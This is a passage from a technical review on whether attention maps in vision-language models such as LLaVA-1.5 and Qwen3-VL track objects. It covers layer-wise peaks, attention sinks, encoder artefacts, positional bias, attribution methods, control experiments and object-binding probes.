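Zeroing attention can also disturb the model for reasons unrelated to image content. When Fan and colleagues blocked all attention from text to image in the first two layers, accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 57.41 percent. When they instead preserved each text position's total attention to the image but directed all of it to a single image token, accuracy returned to 61.98 percent, even though the text could not attend to the other 575 of the 576 image tokens in those layers. The drop therefore came from disturbing the attention weights rather than from losing information about the image.

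Redirecting the attention should not help in layers where the content matters. This held in the middle layers, where blocking reduced accuracy to 51.73 percent and redirecting reduced it further, to 49.42 percent.

The late "review" has a similar problem. If LLaVA-1.5 needed the image at layer 29, removing the image tokens from layer 26 onwards should have hurt its performance, but in Fan and colleagues' test on GQA it barely did. The results may differ because a zeroed token, unlike a removed one, stays in the sequence and can still absorb attention in the softmax while supplying nothing. Nobody has tested this explanation, and until someone does, the "review" is doubtful evidence that attention to objects returns at the end.

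### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu and colleagues also separated the questions that a model answered correctly from those it got wrong. In the deeper layers, the marked region received more attention than the rest of the image in both groups. They call it "seeing but not believing" when the model attends to the right region but still answers wrongly. In one example, the model attends to the correct region but makes up a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

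The phrase overstates the evidence. A bright region on the attention map shows where the model attended, but the model may have failed to read the lettering there, rather than recognising it and then disregarding it.

To test whether the attended regions are useful, Liu and colleagues used them to alter the image. They averaged the maps of a model's best layers, smoothed the result and darkened the rest of the picture. Each pixel was multiplied by

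$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{e}$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is the smoothed attention at that pixel, between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. A region with no attention therefore kept half its brightness, and the most attended region kept all of it. The model then answered the question again using the altered image.

Across eight models and four sets of questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5 to 49.6 percent. But its highlighted regions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention, so the gain can't show that LLaVA-NeXT itself had attended to the right place. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, whose regions did not come from another model, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

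The altered image came with an altered prompt, which told the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. Asking a model to focus on the relevant evidence, without altering the image, changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. The prompt therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though the two prompts were different. Highlighting based on the final layer's attention helped less, by 0.9 to 4.2 points, so the choice of region seems to matter too.

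All four question sets are about reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, so the study is only indirect evidence that attention settles on objects such as a dog on a lawn.

### Models that peak at other depths

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) covers objects more directly. It includes 1,000 images with 31,433 masks for visual concepts, about three quarters of them objects or parts of objects. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each image, and 26 open models all received the same images and captions. The map for "dog" came from the attention of the word "dog" in the caption to the image tokens.

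The score is average precision, which is high when a map ranks the pixels inside the mask above those outside. A random map scores 5.8 percent, and the best model, InternVL3.5-14B, reached 31.2 percent, or 36.9 percent on objects alone. These figures use maps averaged over all layers and heads, so they probably understate how well the best layers perform.

Chen and colleagues scored each layer separately and averaged the results across models by relative depth. Precision started low, peaked at middle-to-late depth and fell sharply near the final layers. In their example maps, attention is diffuse in the early layers, fits the object better in the middle layers, and is sparse or covers only part of the object in the late layers. Attention can therefore become more focused towards the end while matching the object less well.

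Liu and colleagues' results show a similar decline. In all six models whose maps they scored, the second half of the layers located the evidence better than the first half. But in every model, maps from the final layer scored worse than the average of the second half, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.75 compared with 0.66 to 0.80. The final-layer method turns attention into a binary map, which may explain part of the gap.

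Some models do not fit this pattern. Raghu and Pandev selected six-layer blocks at layers 0 to 5 for Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and at layers 15 to 20 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The Qwen models located the evidence with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.77 in their block and did much worse in later layers. The selection formula implies that the peak is at layer 18 for GLM and at layer 3 or earlier for the Qwen models.

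Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that attention to the image in the Qwen3-VL family is strongest in intermediate layers and weaker in early and late ones. They tracked it while the models wrote long answers, taking the highest value among the heads in each layer. The 4B and 32B versions showed the same pattern on all four benchmarks.

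The table gives these results as a percentage of each model's depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers). Differences in how papers number their layers shift the percentages by at most 4 points.

| Model | Measure | Highest layers | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Evidence AUROC | 14, 15, 17, 19 of 32 | 44–59% | Liu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Evidence AUROC | 13–16 of 40 | 33–40% | Liu and colleagues |
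| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Evidence AUROC | 18, 22, 24 of 28 | 64–86% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Evidence AUROC | 49–53, 55, 56 of 64 | 77–88% | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | Evidence AUROC | 17, 19, 21, 23 of 34 | 50–68% | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Evidence AUROC | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 of 62 | 56–94% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (reasoning version) | Evidence AUROC | 0–5 of 36 | 0–14% | Raghu and Pandev |
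| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Evidence AUROC | 15–20 of 40 | 38–50% | Raghu and Pandev |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention to the relevant region, one photograph | near 20 of 32 | about 63% | Song and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Loss of accuracy when the most attended tokens are blocked | 9–15 of 32 (range tested) | 28–47% | Fan and colleagues |
| 26 models, averaged | Average precision | no layer numbers | middle to late | Chen and colleagues |
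| Qwen3-VL-4B and 32B | Amount of attention to the image | no layer numbers | intermediate | Sammani and Deligiannis |

The 26 models in the average probably vary a good deal in where they peak. They include Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models, and the table lists other versions from these families that peak at very different depths.

### Amount and place

Sammani and Deligiannis measured how much attention Qwen3-VL pays to the image, while Raghu and Pandev measured how well its attention separates the relevant region from the rest of the image, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other.

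Suppose an early layer gives the image 10 percent of its attention, and half of that falls on the dog. A middle layer gives the image 40 percent, and a quarter of that falls on the dog. Attention to the image then peaks in the middle layer, but the share of it that falls on the dog peaks in the early layer. The middle layer still gives the dog more of its total attention, 10 percent compared with 5.

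This explanation allows both results to be true, but it is unconfirmed. Raghu and Pandev averaged over the attention heads and used versions of the model trained to reason at length, while Sammani and Deligiannis used the strongest head. Settling the question would require computing both measures in every layer of the same model with the same prompts. Liu and colleagues did this for six models, but not for Qwen3-VL.

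A second apparent conflict concerns only how much attention the image receives. Liu and colleagues report that this amount increases in the deeper layers. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, examined attention layer by layer on 500 photographs and concluded that image tokens receive too little of it. Much of it goes to the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the image.

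Attention to image tokens can rise across layers and still be low. If the attention to a typical image token grows from 5 to 40 percent of the average per token, it has increased eightfold but is still low. Liu and colleagues found that image tokens receive less attention per token than text tokens at every depth. The two curves in their plot appear to cross only because each has its own scale.

Plots of image attention can also slope in opposite directions. If the prompts are the same, the choice between total attention and relative attention per token can't explain this, because the two measures differ only by a factor that is constant across layers, so their curves have the same shape.

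The text position is a more likely cause, since attention averaged over all the words of a question may not follow the same pattern as attention from the last position. The choice of layers could also matter, though both explanations are conjectures. If attention to the image starts high in the first layer or two, collapses by layer 6 and then partly recovers, a plot of the whole decoder would look like a decline, while a plot starting at layer 6 would look like a rise.

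### Text position, task and architecture

Text position might also explain the late decline in Chen and colleagues' results. Their maps come from the position that already holds the word "dog", where the dog may no longer be relevant in the last layers. Liu and colleagues' maps come from the position about to produce the answer, where the evidence should stay useful for longer. But Liu and colleagues' final-layer maps are poor too, so text position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

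The task clearly affects how well attention matches an object. When Chen and colleagues let eight models write their own captions, the average precision rose from 27.9 to 38.8 percent, since models tend to mention things they can readily recognise. It is less clear whether the task also changes which layer is best. Liu and colleagues found that each model's best layers were stable across their four sets of questions, but all four involve reading text. Comparing finding words with finding objects, in the same model and at the same text position, would be more informative.

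Differences between model families are better established. Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to all six models and still found the best layers around the middle in LLaVA, closer to the output in Qwen2.5-VL and at regular intervals in Gemma 3. Four of the seven best layers in Gemma-3-27B (35, 41, 47 and 53) are six apart, which suggests some repeating feature of its architecture. Liu and colleagues mention design choices and training as possible causes but do not settle the question.

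Raghu and Pandev point to DeepStack as an explanation for the early peak in Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-1.5 passes the encoder's output to the decoder only once, while DeepStack also feeds features from multiple encoder levels into several early decoder layers. Attention in those layers could then draw on visual features that the decoder has hardly altered, which might make the relevant region easier to pick out. GLM-4.6V-Flash receives the image only at the input, and its peak is in the middle layers, as in LLaVA.

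The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, two of which belong to the same family. Qwen3-VL also differs from GLM in its training data, encoder and language model. Similarly, more than DeepStack changed between Qwen2.5-VL, which peaks late, and Qwen3-VL. Switching off the extra features in a trained Qwen3-VL would not isolate their effect either, because the model was trained to use them. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use DeepStack and compare their AUROC curves.

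## Why an attention map can look focused without tracking the object

Qwen3-VL-8B's late decoder layers produce attention maps that are sharply focused on the wrong places. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests the model on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. At the model's best layer, the image token with the most attention was on the object in 80 percent of images. At layer 30 of 36, it was never on the object, and about four tokens elsewhere held 66 percent of the attention that the image received.

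Such maps resemble Map B in the 16-patch example, which had low entropy because of a bright spot in the background. The bright tokens are attention sinks, the best-studied of several reasons a map can look focused.

### Attention sinks

Language models often give much of their attention to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the sequence. The usual explanation is that an attention head must put its weight somewhere even when there is no useful information to retrieve, and putting it on a token that contributes almost nothing is harmless.

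Image tokens can play the same role. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues, the same group that identified the localisation heads, noticed that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B received high attention whether the text position held "knife" or "cup", so the cause seemed to lie in the tokens themselves. In these tokens' hidden states, two of the 4,096 entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, were far larger than the rest. The start-of-sequence marker has the same two outliers, which the decoder inherited from Llama 2. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations.

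To detect sinks, Kang and colleagues compare these entries with the overall size of the hidden state:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $D$ is its number of entries and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of outlier entries. The denominator is the root mean square of $x$. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20.

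Suppose one entry of a hidden state is 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a magnitude of 1. The root mean square is then about 15.7, and $\phi$ is about 64, the maximum possible with 4,096 entries. The decoder divides each hidden state by its root mean square before computing queries, keys and values, which shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.06. Almost no information about the patch remains, and all tokens with this outlier end up with similar keys. This helps explain why they attract attention whatever the question is.

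In LLaVA-1.5-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and last until the end. Mann and colleagues' entropy curve for the same model also drops sharply at layer 2, long before the layers that best locate the evidence. The early drop may therefore reflect sinks forming, although nobody has compared the two on the same images.

Kang and colleagues then prevented the text from attending to the sink tokens. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably. They also found that sinks tend to lie in the background, but a token's being in the background is only weak evidence that it is a sink, because most image tokens are there too. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5 percent of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens.

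Since attention to sinks seemed to be wasted, the group tried to put it to use. They first discarded heads that gave the image less than 20 percent of their attention. Among the rest, they kept those in which enough of the image's attention went to tokens other than sinks (at least 50 to 90 percent, depending on the task). In these heads, they took 60 percent of the weight on every sink, including sinks in the text, and added it to the ordinary image tokens:

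$$\alpha'_j = \alpha_j + \Omega\,\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{k \in N}\alpha_k}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the original weight on image token $j$, $\Omega$ is the total weight taken from the sinks, and $N$ is the set of non-sink image tokens. Tokens that already had more attention therefore gained more.

The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 62.0 to 63.5 percent on GQA and from 84.8 to 85.9 percent on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. These gains are small, and the researchers tuned the method on a random tenth of the questions in some of the benchmarks they report. When they applied it to all attention heads, the model could not answer.

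Zhang and colleagues tried a similar redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it increased attention to the object by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed flat in both models. The two groups used different models, questions and rules for choosing heads, so their results do not strictly conflict.

### Finding sinks in other models

The threshold of 20 works for LLaVA-1.5 but not for most other models. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 25 models. The threshold marked under 2 percent of image tokens as sinks in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but 83 to 100 percent in 21 others. In those 21 models, the outlier entry is elevated in nearly every image token, so it doesn't distinguish sinks from other tokens.

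They prefer an older criterion, which compares the outlier with the rest of the layer:

$$\Psi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}}|x_i[d]|}{\text{median}_{j,k}\,|x_j[k]|}$$

An activation counted as massive if its absolute value was at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median of all entries of all tokens in the layer. By this definition, ten models had massive activations in image tokens and fifteen had none. LLaVA-1.5 is among the fifteen, so its sinks are mild by comparison. In its 7B version, the most attended image token typically gets about 7 percent of the attention given to the image, which is 40 times an even share, while in Pixtral-12B the most attended image token gets more than half.

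Zhang and colleagues look at the keys instead, since keys determine how much attention a token attracts. They compare each image token's key with the key of the text token that serves as the main sink:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_{t} - \bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ is the key of the text sink, and $\bar{k}$ is the average key of the image tokens. The measure is near 1 if $k_j$ and $k_t$ differ from $\bar{k}$ in the same direction. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks, and in all seven the measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly.

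The group also tested whether this direction causes the attention. In four models, they gave eight random image tokens the key of the text sink, and those eight then received 91 to 97 percent of the image's attention. Removing the direction from the real sinks reduced their share to zero. In Pixtral-12B, this required shifting the component to its typical value for image tokens instead of to zero.

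Sinks can first appear partway through the decoder, which makes them easy to mistake for an emerging object. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, they appear near half depth and persist until the second-to-last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues show a photograph in which a patch of sky has ordinary activations in Qwen3-VL-8B until block 16, where a massive activation abruptly appears.

How often attention sinks appear also depends on the images. Ngnawé and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B produced massive activations for only 13 percent of everyday photographs, while Zhang and colleagues found about four sinks per image in the larger V\* photographs. The two studies also use different definitions, so researchers should check for sinks on their own images.

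Sinks barely affect some measures. Four sinks among 3,300 image tokens can lower the evidence AUROC by only about 0.001, because almost all pairs of tokens are unaffected. Such sinks therefore cannot explain why Raghu and Pandev's AUROC for Qwen3-VL falls so much after the first few layers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the most attended token was on the object in at most 9 percent of images in the first quarter of the layers. An early map may rank the object fairly high overall even if its maximum is elsewhere, though the two groups also used different images and text positions.

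### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight is only a multiplier. To estimate what a token actually adds, one can multiply its weight by the length of the vector it supplies, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Kang and colleagues write this norm-weighted attention as

$$c_j = \lVert \alpha_j\, x_j W_{OV}\rVert = \alpha_j\,\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert$$

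where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output projections.

Suppose the final position gives a sink an attention weight of 0.70 and a dog token a weight of 0.10. The sink's projected vector has a length of 0.1, and the dog token's has a length of 2. The sink contributes $0.70 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, while the dog token contributes $0.10 \times 2 = 0.20$. An ordinary attention map would show the sink as seven times as bright as the dog token, even though the dog token contributes almost three times as much.

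In real models, attention sinks can receive much of the attention while contributing little to the output. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 29 to 77 percent of the image's attention in the four models that had strong sinks and whose layers could all attend to the whole prompt. In the same models, the sinks' combined contribution was only 3 to 16 percent as long as the full attention output vector. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token.

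Google's Gemma 4 models are an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. When a large image separates the question from the start of the prompt, the question's tokens cannot attend to the usual sink near the start, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted into the window, attention to the strongest image token fell by about two thirds or more.

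Unlike other sinks, these tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Removing them from a map of Gemma 4 would therefore hide tokens the model uses. A token that is bright regardless of the question can contribute little in one model and a lot in another, and attention weights alone do not show how much it contributes.

Norm-weighted attention can also mislead because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both look bright, even though they cancel out. A useful check is to compare the full attention output with and without the suspected sinks. In the four models above, removing the sinks hardly changed the output's direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). In Gemma 4, the similarity was only 0.02 to 0.67.

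### Outlier patches in the image encoder

Image encoders have a related artefact. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), by Darcet and colleagues, analysed it mainly in DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, and the vectors at those patches were unusually long. The patches closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of clear sky do.

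Probes were worse at recovering a patch's position or original pixels from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but the vectors held a lot of information about the image as a whole. The encoder appears to use patches that add little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

Training the encoder with extra tokens, called registers, removes the bright spots from the patches. The registers do not correspond to any patch, and the encoder can use them for storage instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

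*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the problem in other architectures. It marks the longest 2 percent of vectors in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition. A model has the artefact only if the marked vectors also differ in other ways, such as holding less information about their own patch.

Maps from an encoder with registers look cleaner, but they leave out attention to the registers, which have no position in the image grid. Researchers should therefore report, alongside the map, how much attention the registers receive.

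The evidence is mixed on whether the encoder's outliers become sinks in the language decoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the decoder makes little use of them. The tokens that do become sinks are already nearly the same across images when they enter the decoder, with a similarity above 0.95. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), however, counts the encoder's outliers as a second source of sinks. Checking the vectors both at the decoder's input and in later layers covers both possibilities.

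### Preferences for certain positions

A head can also attend more to one part of the image grid regardless of what is there. Many decoders use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between a query and a key depend on how far apart they are in the sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, the bottom row of patches comes just before the question, and the top row comes about 550 positions earlier. A head that attends mostly to nearby tokens would therefore highlight the bottom of any photograph.

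Pixtral-12B has an extreme positional preference. In all but the first few layers, it has a sink at one fixed position on the grid, which holds 76 percent of the image's attention at layer 27. Zhang and colleagues also found a milder preference after removing the sinks. In the late layers of every model, the most attended token was in the outermost row or column several times more often than expected by chance. This preference was absent in the middle layers they used for Qwen3-VL.

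A preference for the centre is harder to notice because photographers tend to put their subject there. On a 4 by 4 grid, a map whose weights decrease with distance from the centre has an evidence AUROC of 1.00 if the object fills the four central patches, and 0.50 if it fills the 2 by 2 block in one corner. It would average 0.75 on a collection with equal numbers of both, although the map contains no information about any of the images.

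Raghu and Pandev's scores for the early layers of Qwen3-VL are about as high. A fixed preference may not contribute to them, but ruling it out would require scoring a fixed map on the same images.

### Image tokens that hold information from elsewhere

When an attention map highlights a lawn patch, the model isn't necessarily using information about the lawn. In LLaVA-1.5, patches exchange information through 23 encoder layers before reaching the decoder, so the lawn patch's vector may also contain information about a dog elsewhere in the image.

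The image tokens can keep exchanging information in the decoder, although this seems to matter little in the early layers. Fan and colleagues redirected the text's attention to a single image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then also blocked attention among the image tokens in the first seven layers. Accuracy on GQA fell only from 61.51 to 60.78 percent.

**Attention rollout** tries to trace information back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Each layer is represented by a matrix with one row per receiving position and one column per source:

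$$\hat{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{l} + I\right), \qquad R^{l} = \hat{A}^{l}R^{l-1}, \qquad R^{0} = I$$

$A^l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each hidden state that passes through the layer unchanged. Multiplying the matrices sums over all paths from an input position to an output position.

In the first layer of a two-layer example, the lawn token puts 90 percent of its attention on the dog token and 10 percent on itself, while the dog token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the final position puts 80 percent of its attention on the lawn token and 20 percent on the dog token, so that layer's map mainly highlights the lawn.

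After the first layer, rollout counts the lawn token as 45 percent dog and 55 percent lawn. In the second layer, the final position's row gives 0.5 to its own earlier state, 0.4 to the lawn token, and 0.1 to the dog token. The dog's total is $0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28$, and the lawn's is $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$. Rollout assigns slightly more of the result to the dog, although the last layer attended mostly to the lawn token.

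Rollout always treats attention and the unchanged hidden state as equal contributors. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it gives the same map whether the answer being explained is "dog" or "cat".

Rollout also compounds the effect of sinks. Suppose every position gives 60 percent of its attention to the first token in each layer, and the first token can attend only to itself. In each layer, rollout then moves 30 percent of the remaining weight to the first token. After ten layers, only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 percent, is left for all other tokens.

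**Gradient-weighted relevance** makes the map depend on the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed it in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For layers in which a single sequence attends to itself, as in LLaVA's decoder, the rule is

$$\bar{A}^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l,h}} \odot A^{l,h}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{l}R$$

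$y$ is the model's score for a chosen word, such as "dog", and $H$ is the number of heads. The derivative estimates how much the score would change if an attention weight changed slightly. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the rule is applied from the first layer to the last.

This method takes value vectors into account. A head adds up its value vectors multiplied by their weights, so the derivative for one weight is

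$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_j} = g \cdot v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector and $g$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the head's output. A sink with a tiny value vector therefore gets little relevance, however large its weight.

Relevance also describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of removing a token completely. If several dog tokens supply the same information, each may appear unimportant because the others can replace it. Discarding negative values hides the evidence against an answer. The method treats each weight as if it could change alone, although the softmax makes the weights depend on one another.

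Both methods trace influence back only as far as the image tokens unless one also applies them to the encoder. A map computed only from the decoder still does not show whether a lawn token's influence comes from the lawn's pixels or the dog's.

### Six controls

The table lists expected results for the photograph of the dog and the ball, where the original question is about the dog.

| Control | If the map tracks the object in question | If it does not |
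|---|---|---|
| Same image, question about the ball | The bright region moves to the ball | Sinks and positional preferences stay in place |
| Same question, another image | The bright region moves with the animal | A positional preference stays, but a sink may move |
| Blank image | Nothing stands out where the dog was | Positional preferences remain and new sinks may appear |
| Centre-only baseline | The model's map scores clearly higher | The scores are similar |
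| Randomly initialised model | The trained model scores clearly higher, and the random one scores near chance | The scores are similar, which suggests a problem with the scoring or a shared positional bias |
| Sinks removed | The brightest region is on the object | The map becomes flat or the brightest region is elsewhere |

Changing the question is the most useful first check. In models that place the image before the text, this leaves the image tokens' hidden states unchanged, so any difference in the map comes from the text. Zhang and colleagues compared each real question with an unrelated prompt on 150 images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the eight most attended image tokens changed most at layers 18 to 21 of 36. The late sinks stayed largely the same across their models. *SAGE* (2026) illustrates the same pattern with three prompts. Switching among them changed the map in the middle layers but hardly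 affected it in the early and final layers.

Switching to an unrelated prompt can show only that the map depends on the text. To test whether the map tracks the object, the second question should be about a different object in the same photograph, and both objects should have annotated outlines.

Changing the image is a less decisive test because sinks can depend on the image too. Ngnawé and colleagues found that noise, blur and similar changes often moved the massive activations to another token. In nine of the ten models with massive activations, changes designed to create or remove them could do so while altering each pixel value by at most 1/255. The yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100 percent of attempts. A bright spot that moves when the image barely changes is therefore unlikely to mark the object.

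An attention map from a blank image can show positional bias, but subtracting it from other maps could introduce new errors because a blank image is unlike anything the model normally receives. In Ngnawé and colleagues' tests, degrading the photographs created massive activations 3,152 times and removed them 476 times.

The centre-only baseline can be a map that fades with distance from the middle of the grid. A stricter baseline uses the model's average map over many other images, which also captures preferences for edges or corners. Both should be scored on the same images as the real map.

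An untrained model is the easiest control to pass. Attention sinks develop during training, so comparing against an untrained model can't reveal whether the trained one has them. Randomising only the decoder is more informative, because it keeps the trained encoder's features and tests whether they alone can produce the pattern.

Deleting the brightest tokens to remove sinks is risky because it can also remove tokens on the object. In Zhang and colleagues' three models without strong sinks, 25 to 86 percent of the tokens that received more than 100 times an even share of attention were on the object. Zhang and colleagues instead changed only the part of a sink's key that resembles the text sink, setting it to the typical value for image tokens.

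In the four models with strong sinks that can attend to the whole prompt, the freed attention went to the text sink rather than the object. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the most attended image token, which had never been on the object, was now on it in 16 to 72 percent of images. When the group used the map to select a region to enlarge with Qwen3-VL-8B, the region missed the object in 78 percent of cases with the original map and 10 percent with the cleaned one.

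The same edit reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 68 to 61 percent, so one should check that the answers stay the same. Removing sinks also automatically raises the object's share of attention. If sinks receive 66 percent of the attention to the image and the object receives 2 percent, removing the sinks raises the object's share to about 6 percent, even though the object receives no more attention than before.

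## How the image encoder groups patches into objects

LLaVA-1.5 passes the photograph through 23 encoder layers before the language decoder computes its first attention map. If the encoder's hidden states already group the dog's patches together, then attention to the dog in the decoder's middle layers only selects an object that the encoder has formed.

An attention map cannot test whether the encoder groups patches into objects, because it has only one value per patch and grouping is a relation between pairs of patches. LLaVA's grid has 165,600 such pairs. If two dogs are lying on a lawn, the map can be bright on both without showing whether the model represents a given ear and a given paw as parts of the same dog.

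### Object outlines in DINO's attention

Much of the research on objects in image encoders builds on DINO, an encoder that learns from images without labels or captions. Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced it in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). During training, DINO receives one crop of an image and learns to predict the output of a teacher network, a slowly updated copy of itself, for a different crop. In the last layer, the class vector's attention followed the outlines of objects, although the training data didn't mark them.

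The training method made a large difference. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports the overlap between masks made from this attention and annotated objects, as a share of the total area the two cover. It was 45.9 percent for DINO and 27.3 percent for an encoder trained on the same images with labels.

These outlines are evidence of location, because they come from a single query. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, contrasts this attention with a comparison between patches:

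$$\alpha_{\text{CLS}} = q_{\text{CLS}}\,k_I^{\top}, \qquad A_I = k_I\,k_I^{\top}$$

Here $q_{\text{CLS}}$ is the query of the class vector and $k_I$ contains the keys of all patches. The vector $\alpha_{\text{CLS}}$ has one entry per patch, and the matrix $A_I$ has one entry per pair of patches. Only $A_I$ could therefore show that two bright patches belong to different dogs.

CLIP, the source of LLaVA's encoder, locates objects less accurately than DINO. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured how much the class vector's attention overlapped with the object, using the best attention head in each layer of several encoders. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all of them, but in later layers it was much lower for CLIP than for encoders trained without labels or captions. CLIP may still group patches into objects, since the class vector could draw on only a few patches while the hidden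 states of the others reflect which object they belong to.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested grouping directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They trained probes to predict from the hidden states of two patches whether both belong to the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. Each photograph had 1,369 patches, and in each round of training the researchers picked 64 at random and compared them in pairs.

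Let $x$ and $y$ be the hidden states of two patches. The linear probe computes a score for each patch and adds the two scores:

$$P_{\text{lin}} = \sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

The quadratic probe multiplies the hidden states instead:

$$P_{\text{quad}} = \sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probe learns the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the hidden states onto shorter vectors, which the probe compares much as an attention head compares a query with a key. $W_2$ is a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows reversed, so swapping the two patches does not change the result.

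Suppose each hidden state had a single entry, +1 for dog patches and −1 for ball patches. The sum of two patches' entries is 2 for two dog patches, −2 for two ball patches and 0 for one of each. A linear probe can't assign a higher same-object probability to both 2 and −2 than to 0, because its output can only rise or only fall as the sum increases. The product of the entries is 1 for both same-object pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, so a quadratic probe can separate them.

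The quadratic probes beat the linear one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the encoder represents IsSameObject in quadratic form. The example suggests a simpler reason, that a sum cannot express whether two things match, however the encoder stores them. A "diagonal" quadratic probe, which multiplies only corresponding entries, also did much better than the linear probe with the same number of weights, so the number of weights does not explain the gap.

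Always predicting "different" would be correct for the 72.6 percent of patch pairs that came from different objects. In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe outperformed all the other probes from the middle layers onwards and peaked at 90.2 percent accuracy.

| Encoder | Highest accuracy (%) | Points above always answering "different" | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 100% |
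| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 82% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 78% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 77% |
| ViT-L trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 11.6 | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 10.3 | 65% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 3.7 | 13% |

DINOv2-Large makes about 64 percent fewer errors than always answering "different" would, CLIP about 38 percent fewer and MAE about 14 percent fewer. MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, has an architecture similar to the others', so its low score suggests that grouping depends on what an encoder is trained to do.

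CLIP's accuracy also stays roughly the same across its layers, so the best layer in the table does not mark where grouping emerges. The comparison may understate CLIP's ability because Li and colleagues enlarged each photograph to match DINOv2's grid of patches, then fed it to CLIP in several 224-by-224-pixel crops. An object that spanned two crops therefore went through the encoder in pieces.

### Two identical cars

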